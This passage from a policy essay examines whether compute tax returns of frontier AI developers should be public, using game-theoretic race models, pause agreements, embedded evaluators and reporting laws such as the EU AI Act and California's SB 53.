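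Faster news helps less reliably when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, and they agree to stop on the same day. Each can keep the agreement, or keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The table gives the expected value of each choice per unit of current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and parameters.

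| Average delay before a stop becomes visible | Race for ever | Stop first, alone | Stop on the agreed day | Race on until there is proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 1 period | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| One third of a period | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.79 |

With a delay of 3.3 periods, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so the agreement can hold (though endless racing is also an equilibrium). With a delay of one period, waiting is safe enough that each firm prefers to wait, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of a third of a period, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing for ever, because a willing rival will soon follow. Even then, two firms that are both willing to stop could race for ever with a probability of up to about 66 per cent.

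At this level of trust, the agreement fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 periods, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. A government that sped up reporting could therefore do harm if the new delay fell between these two values. The length of a period is arbitrary, so we can't tell from the model whether quarterly returns would fall in that range.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also considers the case where a firm's newest system stays hidden for a fixed lag before deployment. A firm that secretly stops pacing and races gains a lead during the lag. Its rival may race in response, but it can't close the gap because both have the same top speed.

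In the earlier example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the discount rate is 3 and the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant 0.9, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. The limit falls to 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7, and to 0.09 at 0.6. Below 0.5 no lag is short enough, while at 1 or above pacing can last however long the lag is. (These limits are calculated from the model's equations.) Transparency therefore affects whether pacing can last, but only when the hazard is moderate.

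Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows a developer's internal research and reports on it before deployment. An evaluator can see how good the hidden system is, while a tax return would show only how much computing the developer did.

### Publishing discoveries instead of chip counts

Gan considers a much fuller openness, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead, and research no longer improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab also takes the full hazard of its research into account. If one of three labs does extra research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as it would if all three did the same. Every lab's finish comes forward by a third as much, and the added hazard is a third as large, so the lab faces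 the same trade-off between the two as someone setting a common rule for all three.

In Gan's main scenario, this slows the labs to the pace of the common rule with no limit on delay. If the contest for the prize disappeared but the labs kept separate frontiers, they would finish about 14 months sooner, and the risk of catastrophe would be roughly twice as high, at 12 per cent.

If a lab's compute tax return were published, its rivals would learn how many chips it used, but each lab would still have its own frontier and secrets, and would gain just as much from arriving early. Similarly, Gan treats monitoring safety compute as a separate policy because it doesn't make any findings public.

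Real open-source releases also fall short of his ideal. If labs publish with a delay, each gets a head start. By his calibration, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Labs may also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

### What would a compute return show?

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information reveals capability itself. A compute total is a much poorer measure of capability because it leaves out algorithms, staff and the quality of unreleased systems. Armstrong and colleagues compare AI research to their case in which teams know nothing, since people know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. On that view, rivals could still not know who was ahead after seeing all of each other's tax returns.

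The total also doesn't show how a developer divides its compute. Suppose two developers each report 100 units, but one uses 50 to serve customers and the other 27. The second has 73 units for everything else, nearly 50% more than the first. A developer could also break a promise to slow down by moving chips from customers to research, or keep it by moving chips the other way, and report the same total in either case. A tax on training compute alone would produce more useful tax returns, but only if the tax office could tell training from other uses.

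Tax reports would also be out of date. A US company whose tax year ends in December normally files its income-tax return by 15 April, or by October with an extension. In April, the average day covered by the return is about nine and a half months old. If compute doubles every six months, the developer will by then have about three times as much as it had on that day. That delay is longer than many of the leads in this race. Companies report federal excise taxes every quarter. The average day covered by a quarterly return would be about two and a half months old at filing, and compute would have grown by about a third since then.

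Rivals may not need each other's tax returns. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing already shows what it spends on compute, so anyone could estimate its tax bill. A published return would reveal more about a private company, or one that reports compute together with other costs.

### Reporting laws and tax secrecy

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a tax return for compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. It must also document the compute used in training, and regulators can demand those documents. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but officials must protect trade secrets, so rivals can learn that a model is on the list without learning how much compute went into it. The notice arrives far sooner than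 an annual tax return would, but it covers only one model, not the developer's total compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models when they release them. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The law uses compute to decide whom it covers but doesn't require a running total of compute. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

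The United States briefly had a broader rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government their large training runs and the total computing power of their biggest clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

American tax law is stricter about secrecy than any of these rules. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes federal returns confidential, and an official who deliberately discloses one without authority commits a felony. The government may publish statistics only in a form that doesn't identify a taxpayer, which would be hard to do for a tax with two or three large payers. Even so, Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the tax authority, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to news organisations, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024.

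Governments can make tax information public. Norway publishes what people and companies earn and pay in tax, and Congress could write a disclosure rule into a new compute tax. Taxes on buildings are harder to hide because local property-tax assessments in the United States are usually public.

### Choosing who sees the return

Confidential tax returns suit a race in which rivalry is high and a small lead nearly guarantees victory, because rivals in such a race cut their precautions sharply when they discover that they are close. Confidentiality has little downside in Gan's model, where publishing the returns wouldn't slow anybody down.

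Public tax returns suit the races in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where luck matters more, provided that compute is a good guide to capability. They would also help if each side greatly overestimated the other, as the US Air Force did. But if the totals looked close while the developers' real capabilities were far apart, publication might start a race that accurate information would prevent.

A published total hides each developer's tax bill only if there are many taxpayers. A government could add frontier developers' payments to those of banks, film studios and other large users of computing, so that no developer could work out a rival's bill by subtracting its own. The total would still show the public how much the tax raised.

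Publishing tax returns after a delay is a reasonable compromise in any race where compute grows quickly. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, it would have 16 times as much as a two-year-old return showed. Rivals would learn little about its current position, but researchers could still check whether the tax had slowed anybody. The delay would make the returns useless for policing an agreement to pace development.

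Such an agreement needs prompt evidence about hidden systems and how developers use their chips. An embedded evaluator could provide this evidence, but a tax office probably couldn't. The evaluator could use the tax returns to check whether a developer's computing logs were complete, without showing the returns to the developer's rivals. For the tax itself, confidential quarterly returns with delayed publication look safest, because compute totals are too crude to bring most of the benefits that openness has in the models.
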